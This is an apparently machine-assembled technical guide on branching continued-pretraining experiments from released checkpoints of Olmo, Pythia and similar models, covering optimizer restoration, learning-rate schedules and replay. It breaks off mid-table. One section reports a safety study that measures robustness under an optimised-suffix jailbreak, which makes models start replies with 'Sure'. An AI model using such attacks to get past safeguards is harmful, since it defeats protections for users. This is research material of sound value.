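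**Researchers can use fictional subject matter.** Baines and colleagues invented the charter and its terminology so that associations from pretraining would not affect the results. No base model can have been trained on the charter before, but all of them have been trained on text about profit, fairness and following rules, and the general associations they learned may differ. A researcher may also want to measure how well documents about a real subject, such as AIs and shutdown, compete with what the model already learned about it, and an invented charter can't show this.

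**An open corpus is worth searching.** An exact search for names or phrases is quick, but it returns false matches and misses paraphrases. Some hits for "Claude" in the search of Olmo 3's corpus, for example, could be about paintings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo 3's data by meaning. It converted each text to a vector, retrieved the training texts closest to each benchmark question, and used a language model to judge a sample of the matches. The search found paraphrases of test questions and several logic puzzles copied word for word.

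Ettinger and colleagues removed benchmark questions mainly from Olmo 3's later stages, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. A search for these questions should therefore cover the pretraining corpus as well as the midtraining mix.

Searching by meaning takes so much compute that the researchers examined only a random 1 per cent of the pretraining mix. Such a sample will include common kinds of text but can easily miss rare ones. If the full corpus contained 50 relevant documents, the chance of finding none would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Even a complete search can't establish how strongly the documents affected the model. Nadkarni and colleagues found that standard ways of matching documents to test questions did not fully explain what a model knew, so a researcher who finds relevant text still has to train a model with or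 without it to measure its effect.

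## Choosing the checkpoint to branch from

The open families include checkpoints from throughout training, so a researcher who uses one of these families has to choose where in the run to branch. Branching from an early checkpoint should come closer to training from scratch, because it repeats more of the training with the altered text and leaves less earlier learning to overcome. But it takes more compute, and a researcher who doesn't have enough to continue to the end of the original run is left with a weaker model.

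### The cost of an earlier start

Let C be the compute for the whole original run, and r the fraction of it that a branch repeats. Then

compute for one branch = r × C

compute for k treated branches and one shared control branch = (k + 1) × r × C

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Each run took six to seven days on 32 H100s, or about 5,000 GPU-hours.

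| Branch point | Fraction repeated | Tokens per branch | H100-hours per branch | Relevant documents already read | Learning rate, % of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% through the run | 5% | 30 billion | 250 | 95% | 0.6 |
| Halfway | 50% | 300 billion | 2,500 | 50% | 50 |
| 5% through the run | 95% | 570 billion | 4,750 | 5% | 99.4 |

The fifth column assumes that relevant documents are spread evenly through the corpus. The last column assumes a cosine learning-rate schedule that falls to zero and ignores the warmup.

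If each branch trains for a fraction r of a full run, one treated branch and one control branch together take 2r of a full run's compute. When r is above one half, that is more than training a single model from scratch on the altered corpus. A researcher with the original data and code could compare that model directly with the released one. When k treated branches share a control, the break-even point is r = k/(k + 1), or 83 per cent for five treated branches.

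A late branch that keeps to the original schedule can change the model less than one would expect from its token count. Liu and colleagues derive a theoretical upper bound on how far the weights can move during a late phase. The bound is the product of the step size, the largest gradient and the sum, over the steps in that phase, of a factor that never rises during training. If that factor follows the cosine schedule above, the last 5 per cent of training contributes 0.02 per cent of the whole run's sum, the last half contributes 18 per cent, and the last 95 per cent contributes 90 per cent. A branch from a very late checkpoint therefore needs a higher learning rate than the original run had at that point.

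### Swapping pronouns near the end of training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with this design in *Pythia*. They had trained models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each, in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints per model. For the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, they went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and restored the optimizer state. They then repeated the last 7 per cent of training on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did the same over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 per cent of training.

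They measured gender bias with WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to the stereotyped pronoun, and CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. The swap reduced bias on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. On CrowS-Pairs, bias fell most in the larger models, which had started with more of it. The swap had little effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text.

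Training on the swapped text for 7 per cent of a run was enough to reverse a measured bias. But the swap left few masculine pronouns in the text, a much larger change than balancing the corpus would be. Biderman and colleagues did not train a model from scratch on the swapped text, so nobody knows how much a full run would have changed the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues later reduced bias with a similar swap at intermediate Olmo 2 checkpoints.

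The choice of checkpoint may matter little for verbatim memorisation. Biderman and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The passages that the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised were spread evenly from the start of its training data to the end.

Other effects depend on abilities that develop partway through training. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered factual questions more accurately when the relevant terms were more frequent in the training data, but only after about 45 per cent of the run. A researcher who branched from an early checkpoint, changed the frequency of those terms and stopped before that point would probably have found no effect.

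### Introducing safety data at different points

Sam and colleagues varied when safety interventions began. Two models first trained only on safe text, then switched to a mix that included the interventions, one after 20 per cent of its 600 billion tokens and the other after 60 per cent. A third model received the interventions from the start, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

The interventions altered harmful material but kept it in the corpus. A language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts and explain the dangers, and turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one set of runs, the researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful text, with a 5 per cent chance at each token position.

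Two decoding methods produced the answers. Ordinary top-k sampling draws each token from the ten most probable ones. SafeBeam keeps ten partial answers at a time and discards the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of continuing with the harmful-text tag. The table shows which starting point produced the fewest harmful answers.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
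| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further finetuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with an optimised suffix | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The finetuning test used one pass over school mathematics problems, because even harmless finetuning can weaken a model's safety training. In one place, Sam and colleagues describe 0 per cent as a good start for this test too, so it may differ little from 20 per cent. The suffix attack searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model begin its reply with "Sure".

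SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the tag accurately, and a model trained with the tag from the start has had the most training in predicting it. The models' internal activations fit this explanation. Linear classifiers trained to tell safe from unsafe web text using each model's final-layer activations did best on the models with the earliest interventions, and the advantage was larger when the data included the tag. The same trend appeared in the first and middle layers, though the classifiers were less accurate there.

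Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag's probability, so a model can distinguish harmful text clearly and still produce it. Better internal separation therefore doesn't necessarily lead to safer answers. Sam and colleagues suspect that safety data introduced too early interferes with learning basic language and teaches shallow rules, while a model with stable representations learns more deeply from the same data. They did not test this explanation. It is also unclear why the early start lost its advantage with SafeBeam under the suffix attack.

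The models that started on the modified mix at 0, 20 and 60 per cent of training saw 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of it, so the amount of safety data changed along with the timing. But the amount alone can't explain why the model with the most safety data was not the safest under ordinary sampling. Recency can't explain it either, since all three models ended on the same mix. The error margins for ordinary sampling reflect only five repeated samples from each model, not variation between pretraining runs. The models also differed in ability. The earliest start averaged 37.2 per cent accuracy on seven general benchmarks and the 60 per cent start averaged 35.6, while their scores on the trivia test were 12.7 and 5.8.

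A researcher who wants to imitate a from-scratch run needs the checkpoint that gives the closest result, which may not be the one that gives the strongest effect. Here, starting at 60 per cent would have overstated the base model's safety under ordinary sampling and understated it under SafeBeam. A branch from a released checkpoint could differ even more from a from-scratch run, because most released models have already trained on some harmful text, while these models trained on safe text before the switch.

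### Timing and share in midtraining

If a late start weakens an intervention, a researcher might try to compensate by increasing the new documents' share of the text. Liu and colleagues tested this with code, using models of 70 and 160 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. They introduced the code at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens into training and varied its share from 10 to 80 per cent.

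With an early start, training on 80 per cent code gave the lowest error on code after finetuning. With a start at 105 billion tokens, 80 per cent did much worse than 10 per cent. Error also rose when later starts were paired with larger shares of code: 10 per cent from 42 billion tokens, 20 per cent from 63 billion and 30 per cent from 84 billion. If each phase ran to the end of training, these models received about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so the later starts did worse despite more training on code.

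A second comparison, on the 160-million-parameter model, supports the same conclusion. When the model was trained without code, its error on Python after finetuning was 2.314. Training on 20 per cent code from 12.6 billion tokens lowered it to 2.134, while switching entirely to code at 83 billion tokens lowered it to 2.219. The late switch gave the model about twice as much code but roughly half the improvement. It also raised the error on general web text above that of the model trained without code, perhaps because the late phase contained no general text.

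Liu and colleagues explain these results by a "plasticity window", a period in which the model can still adapt easily to a new kind of text. The learning rate could account for part of this, since on their cosine schedule it had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. But a low learning rate alone doesn't explain why more code made the late models worse at code. Rewarming the learning rate in a branch might restore some of the lost plasticity, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

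These results come from small models learning a skill, and the pattern may not hold for dispositions. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a late training phase with 50% synthetic documents changed the model's choices more than an earlier phase with 1%.

### Checkpoints with a high learning rate

An intermediate checkpoint is usually saved while the learning rate is still high, and it performs worse than a model that has completed its schedule. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules to checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They finetuned all four on 100,000 examples before testing them on the two easiest levels of a mathematics benchmark.

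| Model | Language tests, % | Level 1 mathematics, % | Level 2 mathematics, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full schedule | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| Cut at 20 billion from the longer run | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion tokens, full schedule | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Cut at 40 billion from the longer run | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The mathematics columns give the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The language tests showed little of the difference between the cut checkpoint and the fully trained model. The gap on those tests was only about 0.3 points, but at 40 billion tokens the cut checkpoint solved only about half as many level 1 mathematics problems.

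This is a problem for anyone who treats an intermediate checkpoint as a finished model, but less so for a researcher who branches from it and completes a learning rate decay schedule before testing. The control branch must go through the same decay.

An earlier checkpoint can also be only slightly weaker than the final one. In the same project, a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on language tests rose from about 46 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 52 per cent at 80 billion, then by less than a point over the next 80 billion. Qi and colleagues found that gains from general pretraining levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Many released models were trained far beyond that range, so a checkpoint from halfway through training may have most of the final model's ability on such tests.

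### Heavily trained models

Very long pretraining can make a model easier to damage in later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B on human preference data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after finetuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 per cent lower on standard benchmarks. Its overall performance fell to that of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

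The public checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in training length. To remove the difference in learning rate, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete schedule. They then either finetuned the models or added random noise to their weights. For a given amount of noise or finetuning learning rate, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Beyond some point, this extra loss outweighed the gain from longer pretraining.

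Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Each newly learned pattern lowers the error but gives later changes to the weights another direction in which to do harm. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth pattern, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise. Learning the pattern then changes the error after noise by at least

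(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

This is positive when σₙ is smaller than 2dγ², so learning patterns weaker than that makes the perturbed model worse. The turning point comes earlier with larger perturbations.

A smaller finetuning learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually increased the error on web text after finetuning on four of the tasks tested.

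The same reversal did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, it appeared beyond roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. If this ratio determines when the effect begins, which these experiments don't establish, some popular released models could be close to that point.

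Springer and colleagues tested finetuning and random noise in their main experiments, so applying the result to continued pretraining is an inference. The noise experiments suggest that any sufficiently large change to the weights could do similar damage. One of the finetuning tasks was also training on Python code, which closely resembles continued pretraining. But continued pretraining often includes replay, which Springer and colleagues mention as a possible remedy and leave to later work.

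In a data experiment, the synthetic documents may change the weights more than the control text does, and so do more damage to the model. An experiment that starts from a heavily trained base should therefore test general ability on both branches.

### Which checkpoint to use

Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4.5 were released without intermediate checkpoints, so the only option is to branch from the final base checkpoint. For other models, the final base checkpoint is the right start for studying what further training does to a finished base model, or for building a test model with a chosen trait. It needs the fewest new tokens and already has the model's full abilities. However, the learning rate usually has to be rewarmed, and the results provide the least evidence about the effects of exposure to data early in pretraining.

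If the developers released a checkpoint from just before the learning-rate decay, it is a good default for imitating the addition of documents during pretraining. The model already has nearly all its abilities, and the branches with and without the added documents can both continue at the existing learning rate and then go through the same decay. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, this checkpoint comes at the end of the constant phase. A cosine schedule has no such boundary, but 60 per cent of the way through, the learning rate is still about a third of its peak. If the developers added a midtraining stage with text similar to the intervention, it is better to branch before that stage, so that the model has read less of that text.

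Branching from an early checkpoint is worth the compute when the intervention removes text, relabels the corpus or is meant to affect how the model first learns a subject, because a model at a late checkpoint has already trained on most of the original data. The branch should run until the model can pass the planned tests, ideally to the end of the original token budget. If this means repeating more than about half of the original run, training from scratch may take no more compute and would test the intervention directly.

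A researcher who is unsure can branch from two points, such as halfway and 80 per cent of the way through, with a control for each. The four branches together take 1.4 times the compute of the original run, so this is practical mainly with small models. If the effect changes sign or size between the two points, the later branch is a poor guide to a from-scratch run. Similar effects are more encouraging, but both branches could still differ from a from-scratch run. In Sam and colleagues' base models, starting 20 or 60 per cent of the way through gave safer answers under ordinary sampling than starting from the beginning.

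## Restoring data order, optimizer state and schedule

To repeat part of the original run from a checkpoint, a researcher has to restore everything else that affected training at that point. If the restoration is complete, the interruption does no harm. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a study of training on intermittently available hardware, found that an idle gap changed nothing when the run kept its optimizer state and resumed its schedule where it had stopped. If anything is missing, both the treated and control branches differ from the run the researcher meant to repeat.

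### What to restore

| Part | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Weights | The branch starts from a different model. |
| Optimizer averages | The first updates have the wrong size and direction. |
| Learning rate at that step | Each document changes the model more or less than it did originally. If the schedule restarts at zero, the run repeats its warmup and returns to the peak rate. |
| Batch size | The same text produces a different number of updates, and the optimizer averages no longer fit the gradients. |
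| Tokenised data in order | The branch reads different documents, possibly not the ones the researcher edited. |
| Position in the data | The model rereads some text or skips some. |
| Code version | Defaults for shuffling, or for packing documents into sequences, can change without an error message. |
| Numerical precision | Small updates can disappear in rounding. |

Data order is easy to lose because a new shuffle or a slightly different tokeniser moves documents to other batches. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, recommends downloading its tokenised files instead of tokenising the corpus again, although unpacking them takes over a day.

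Changing the batch size can disturb training even when the data are right. *COPUS* (2026) describes a system that changes the batch size and learning rate during training. The loss sometimes spiked when both increased, because the average of squared gradients still reflected the smaller batches. The loss recovered within a few steps.

Precision matters because an update can be smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format used to store the weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update below about 0.00006 leaves a weight of that size unchanged. Training programs usually avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. If the developers released only 16-bit weights, converting them to 32 bits before training prevents further losses but can't recover the digits already rounded off.

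### Why empty averages distort the first steps

For each weight w, with gradient g at step t, AdamW updates two running averages:

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The algorithm corrects for this and then changes the weight:

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

new w = w − η × m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − η × λ × w

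Here η is the learning rate, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and λ sets how fast weights shrink towards zero. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps, respectively.

Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.1 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 1. If the optimizer's running averages are restored, much of this variation cancels out in m, and a typical update is about a quarter of the learning rate η. If the averages are reset to zero and t restarts at one, m̂ equals the current batch's gradient g and √v̂ equals its absolute value. The first update then has size η, however small the gradient, and its direction depends on a single batch, whose gradient has the same sign as the average only 54 per cent of the time. Nearly every weight in the model takes such a step at once.

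Keeping the old step count t while losing the averages causes a different error. When t is large, the correction has almost no effect, so the first update is about η × (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂). That is 0.45η for β₂ = 0.95, but 3.2η for β₂ = 0.999. With β₂ = 0.999, a constant gradient would increase the update to about 6.5η by the tenth step. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) traces loss spikes to this mechanism in a method that removes connections during training and later regrows them with empty averages. A researcher without the averages should therefore restart the correction's step count at zero but keep the learning-rate schedule at its original position.

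With β₂ = 0.95, the optimizer's moving averages fill within a few dozen steps, which is a negligible part of a long continuation but a sizeable part of a 150-step experiment.

Slightly wrong optimizer averages may do little lasting damage. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* rescaled a 12-layer model's weights without changing its outputs, then continued training with averages that no longer matched the weights. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended 0.056 higher than in the untouched control, whether the mismatch affected half the layers or all of them. Converting the averages correctly still left perplexity about 0.06 higher, so the mismatch itself seems to have had almost no effect. The experiment tested out-of-date averages, so the result may not hold when the averages restart from zero.

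Adam can produce loss spikes without any interruption, so a spike after resumption doesn't prove that there was a mistake. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) demonstrates this on a simple quadratic function with a very small learning rate. Logging the size of the squared gradients relative to v, Adam's running average of them, helps with diagnosis. In the image-and-text models of *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), a measure of this mismatch jumped one to eight steps before a loss spike. A jump in the first few steps after resumption therefore suggests a problem with the restored averages.

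### The acceptance test

Before changing any text, the researcher should check that the restored set-up can reproduce a stretch of the original run.

1. Choose two consecutive released checkpoints, A and B, and obtain the text that the model read between them, in order.
2. Load A and run a few benchmarks without training it. The scores should match any that the developers published for that checkpoint.
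3. Train for about 50 steps and compare the loss with the developers' log. If the data are in the right order, the two curves should rise and fall together, because some batches are harder than others.
4. Train from A to B on the original text three to five times.
5. Compare the loss and the planned behavioural tests with those of B.
6. Repeat one run with a deliberate mistake, such as starting 100 batches too late, to learn whether the test would detect it.

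B is one more run of the same process, so its score should resemble those of the repeats. If scores are normally distributed, B's score will fall within about three standard deviations of the mean of five repeats 95% of the time. With only three repeats, the estimate of the standard deviation is so uncertain that the margin widens to about five standard deviations.

Similarity to the released weights is, by itself, a poor criterion for whether a restart reproduces the original run. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes restarting Pythia 70M from the released step-0 checkpoint on two versions of the corpus. After 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between the retrained and released weights was 0.933 on the right version and 0.922 on the wrong one, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. Either figure alone could be mistaken for the result of an imperfect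 reproduction, and only comparing them shows which corpus fits better. The sixth step of the acceptance test provides such a comparison.

For Olmo 2 7B, an interval of 1,000 steps contains about 4.2 billion tokens. At the speed that Tice and colleagues reported for a model of similar size, each repeat would take roughly 150 H100-hours. A researcher without enough compute for several repeats can run a shorter interval and compare the results with the log, but won't have a released checkpoint at the end of that interval to test.

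### Editing the early training of Olmo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues resumed Olmo 2 7B from the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 and trained for 150 steps, or about 630 million tokens. For the 1B model, they wanted more closely spaced checkpoints than the release offered, so they reran the first 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500. Each 1B experiment covered 500 steps, or about 1.05 billion tokens. They restored the optimizer state and kept the original learning rate and schedule.

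For the knowledge tests, they chose questions that the model first answered correctly at the end of the interval and kept answering correctly at later checkpoints. They replaced matching documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training. More than 96 per cent of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals, so almost all the other text stayed in place. To speed up learning instead, they brought relevant documents forward from the next stretch.

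| Test | Change to the text | Documents changed, % | Result on the chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Remove documents that name both halves of the fact | 0.5–4.7 | Accuracy fell but stayed well above the guessing baseline |
| Facts | Remove documents that name either half | 17.3–43.7 | The model did not learn the facts |
| Facts | Add documents that name both halves | 1.3–9.9 | Accuracy rose, but not to 100% |
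| Pronoun bias | Swap pronouns where a stereotyped profession appears | 4.5–12.1 | Bias fell in both models |
| Multiple choice | Remove the best keyword matches | 3.8–21.3 | Accuracy fell by 12.7 to 41.5 points |
| Multiple choice | Remove the best matches by meaning | 3.5–14.4 | Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 30.4 points |

The pronoun swap changed less than one per cent of the tokens, which makes it the most precise of these interventions. Bias was measured as how much better the model did when a pronoun matched the stereotype of a profession. It fell for both male- and female-stereotyped professions, and fell more in the 1B model. The 7B result is based on only 29 sentence pairs for one group and 18 for the other.

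For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring documents per question from each search method. The effects varied widely between benchmarks. Removing keyword matches lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 84.8 to 46.8 per cent on the chosen MMLU questions, but only from 78.0 to 65.3 per cent on the OpenBookQA questions. Adding the best keyword matches early raised accuracy by 7.5 to 47.5 points on questions the model would otherwise have learned later.

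These effects may not last, since the researchers tested the models as soon as each interval ended. Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked individual batches during training and found that the model predicted a batch much better right after training on it, then lost much of that gain. To find out which effects last, a researcher could continue training both branches on the same unedited text and test them again.

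### Why identical runs differ

The multiple-choice results also show how much variation comes from the hardware. The researchers chose one set of questions that the original run had answered correctly and another that it had not yet learned, so its scores on them were 100 per cent and zero. Reruns from the same checkpoint on identical text had average accuracies of 78 to 90 per cent on the first set and scored 12 to 21 per cent on the second. Questions on the verge of being learned are especially likely to switch between right and wrong, so overall accuracy probably varies much less.

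A released checkpoint can't replace control branches trained on unedited text when the test items were selected from the checkpoint's own answers. Comparing the edited runs with the original run would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the edits. On OpenBookQA, the 1B model trained without the best keyword matches scored 70.2 per cent, about 30 points below the original run. But reruns on unedited text averaged 88.7 per cent, so the edits account for only 18.5 points of the gap.

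Computers round after each addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order gives a slightly different total. Training on many GPUs splits the sum into parts, and the order can vary between runs, so even the developers can't repeat a run exactly. The checkpoints in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* come from the Allen Institute for AI's own rerun, which started from the official step-0 weights but did not match the original run.

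In the attempt to reproduce Pythia 2.8B, software versions and GPU type made little difference. The author found that the number of partial batches each GPU adds up before an update mattered most, and cites Claude's suggestion that rounding explains this. The evidence is mixed, because with eight GPUs, going from 32 partial batches to 16 brought the weights closer to the released ones, but going from 16 to 8 barely did. Until the causes are clearer, it's safest to use the same number of GPUs and divide the batch the same way in every branch, and to repeat each condition.

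### Why the model still learned many facts

After Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that named both halves of a fact, the model still learned many of the facts. Earlier batches can't fully explain this, because the model answered questions about these facts wrongly at the start of the interval and did not learn them when the researchers removed every document that named either half. Other documents in the same interval must therefore have helped, perhaps by mentioning one half in an informative context. The stricter removal replaced up to 53 per cent of the tokens, which could have affected learning more generally, but accuracy on other questions hardly changed.

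Imperfect matching is another problem. GPT-5 rated 10 to 61 per cent of sampled matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and search method. Its ratings agreed only moderately with a human judge's. The check also doesn't measure how many useful documents the search missed. If removing matched documents has little effect, the researcher should try a broader matching rule before concluding that the model doesn't depend on that kind of text.

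### Which suites release enough

| Suite | What researchers can use | What is missing or needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | Resumable checkpoints, training settings, data files and logs | AI2 no longer maintains the original code repository |
| First OLMo, 2024 | Checkpoints, training settings and data-order files | Some optimizer files |
| Olmo 3 | Checkpoints, data and a tool for inserting text | Optimizer files for the chosen checkpoint |
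| Pythia | Tokenised data in order, a batch viewer and checkpoints, many with optimizer files | Complete relaunch instructions and consistent optimizer coverage |

Olmo 2 is the safest choice, because Nadkarni and colleagues have already resumed two of its models. AI2's *OLMo* code repository links to checkpoints in the training program's format. The final 7B and 13B models are averages of several runs, though, so they have no optimizer state. An exact resumption has to start from one of the component runs or an earlier checkpoint.

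Bordt and Pawelczyk's tool, *Pretrain Experiments*, continues training Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints with text inserted at exact positions in the training data. It requires modified versions of AI2's training programs, so the acceptance test should use them too.

Biderman and colleagues released tools for reconstructing Pythia's batches, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* provides checkpoints for every released step of the 1B model in the training program's format. An independent review, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, found optimizer files, schedule positions and random-number states in many such repositories, but coverage was uneven. It recommends treating exact continuation as unproven until one replayed step gives the expected loss and weights.

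A researcher should confirm that the optimizer files exist before planning an exact resumption from Amber, Marin, Apertus, SmolLM3 or Deep Ignorance. Exact resumption is impossible with model families for which only the weights are public, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

### Known defects in released checkpoints

A set-up can fail the acceptance test because the released file is wrong. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) report in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the Pythia 1B checkpoint labelled step 116,000 contains weights from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, but those labelled 116,000 don't fit between them. The error dates from the first upload, and users can't repair it. Anyone working near that point should test from step 115,000 to step 117,000 instead.

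*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) excluded Pythia 2.8B because its checkpoints and data order did not seem to match. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) then tested whether the model's predictions reflected the order of its training text. The version labelled "deduplicated", meaning that its corpus should contain no repeated documents, matched the order of the ordinary corpus (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰) but not the deduplicated one (p = 0.91). The reproduction attempt likewise suggests that this version was trained on the ordinary corpus, since training on that corpus consistently produced weights closer to the released ones. It also found that recent uploads of the ordinary 2.8B model contained copied or mismatched files, which EleutherAI has begun to fix.

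Other Pythia labels have changed meaning. Until late February 2026, the repositories named for the ordinary 14M and 31M models held models trained on the deduplicated corpus. In the archived first versions of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, "step 1000" means 500 optimizer updates, so a researcher who took the label literally would restore the wrong learning rate. It's worth recording the exact file revision as well as the model's name and step.

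### When the optimizer state is missing

Adam's averages take up twice as much space as the weights, so developers often leave them out of releases. Sometimes the files exist but the links don't work. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, rahuln (2025) asked for the missing files of the first OLMo 7B. An AI2 developer replied that someone had deleted them by mistake, and restored the first five checkpoints about two weeks later.

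If the optimizer state files are gone but the data order is known, the researcher can rebuild approximate averages m and v by setting the learning rate to zero and processing the last 100 or so batches before the checkpoint. The weights stay at their released values while m and v accumulate realistic gradient statistics. With β₂ = 0.95, the initial zeros then account for less than one per cent of v. The match won't be exact because the original averages came from weights that were still changing, and the set-up still has to pass the acceptance test.

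Without the original data, the researcher can start with empty optimizer averages, raise the learning rate gradually and train on ordinary text for a few hundred steps before introducing the intervention. The researcher can then save the full training state and start both branches from it, so that both have the same filled averages. The shared steps move the model slightly away from the released checkpoint, but the distorted first updates happen before the model trains on the documents under study.

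## Setting the learning rate and the share of old data

Most released models don't let a researcher resume the original learning rate schedule, so the researcher has to write a new one. Developers usually lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak or to zero by the end of training, so training on new documents at the final rate would change the weights only a little or not at all. Raising the rate again, called rewarming, speeds up both learning and forgetting. Mixing in old data, called replay, limits the forgetting, but when the token budget is fixed it leaves fewer tokens for the documents under study.

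### How the schedules work

Nearly every schedule starts with a warmup. Over the first W steps, the rate rises in a straight line:

rate at step t = peak × t/W

A cosine schedule then lowers it to a chosen minimum at the last step, T:

rate at step t = minimum + (peak − minimum)/2 × (1 + cos(π × (t − W)/(T − W)))

In a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. The formula includes T, the total number of tokens, so the researcher has to fix that number in advance. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the decay takes up only the last 10 to 20 per cent of the run, so the researcher can decide later when to stop.

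In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues propose a learning rate schedule with no fixed end. The rate rises to a peak, then falls to a constant value and stays there for as long as new data arrive. To get a finished model, the developer copies a checkpoint and trains the copy further while lowering the rate. The original run continues.

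Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found a formula for how the schedule affects validation loss, the average error in predicting held-out text:

loss = L₀ + A/S₁^α − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen, and each fall takes a few thousand steps to have its full effect. L₀, A, C and α are constants fitted to the data. A high rate increases S₁ and a falling rate increases S₂, so the best schedule balances the two. Rewarming reduces S₂, which raises the loss. Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, then used it to predict the loss in runs three times as long, including one with several rewarmings, to within about 0.2 per cent on average.

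### Early experiments with rewarming and replay

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, took a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. They trained it further on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources, without mixing in any of the Pile. The length of the warmup made no lasting difference. Starting at the peak learning rate with no warmup caused a spike in the loss, but after 50 billion tokens the model had caught up with those that had a warmup. A higher peak rate lowered the final loss on SlimPajama and raised it on the Pile. The rewarmed models also predicted SlimPajama better than a model trained on it from scratch.

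In their experiments, a model trained at a constant learning rate did best on SlimPajama during the first 100 billion tokens, and models with a rewarmed learning rate overtook it only later. The early result matters more for short experiments, and most data experiments end long before the rewarmed models take the lead.

Ibrahim and colleagues added replay, which mixes old data into the new, and compared their models with ones trained from random weights on both datasets together. They took 405-million-parameter models pretrained on the Pile and continued training them on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. They raised the learning rate to its original peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it to a tenth of that. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. Before the extra training, the models' loss on the Pile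 was 2.17.

| Replay share | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
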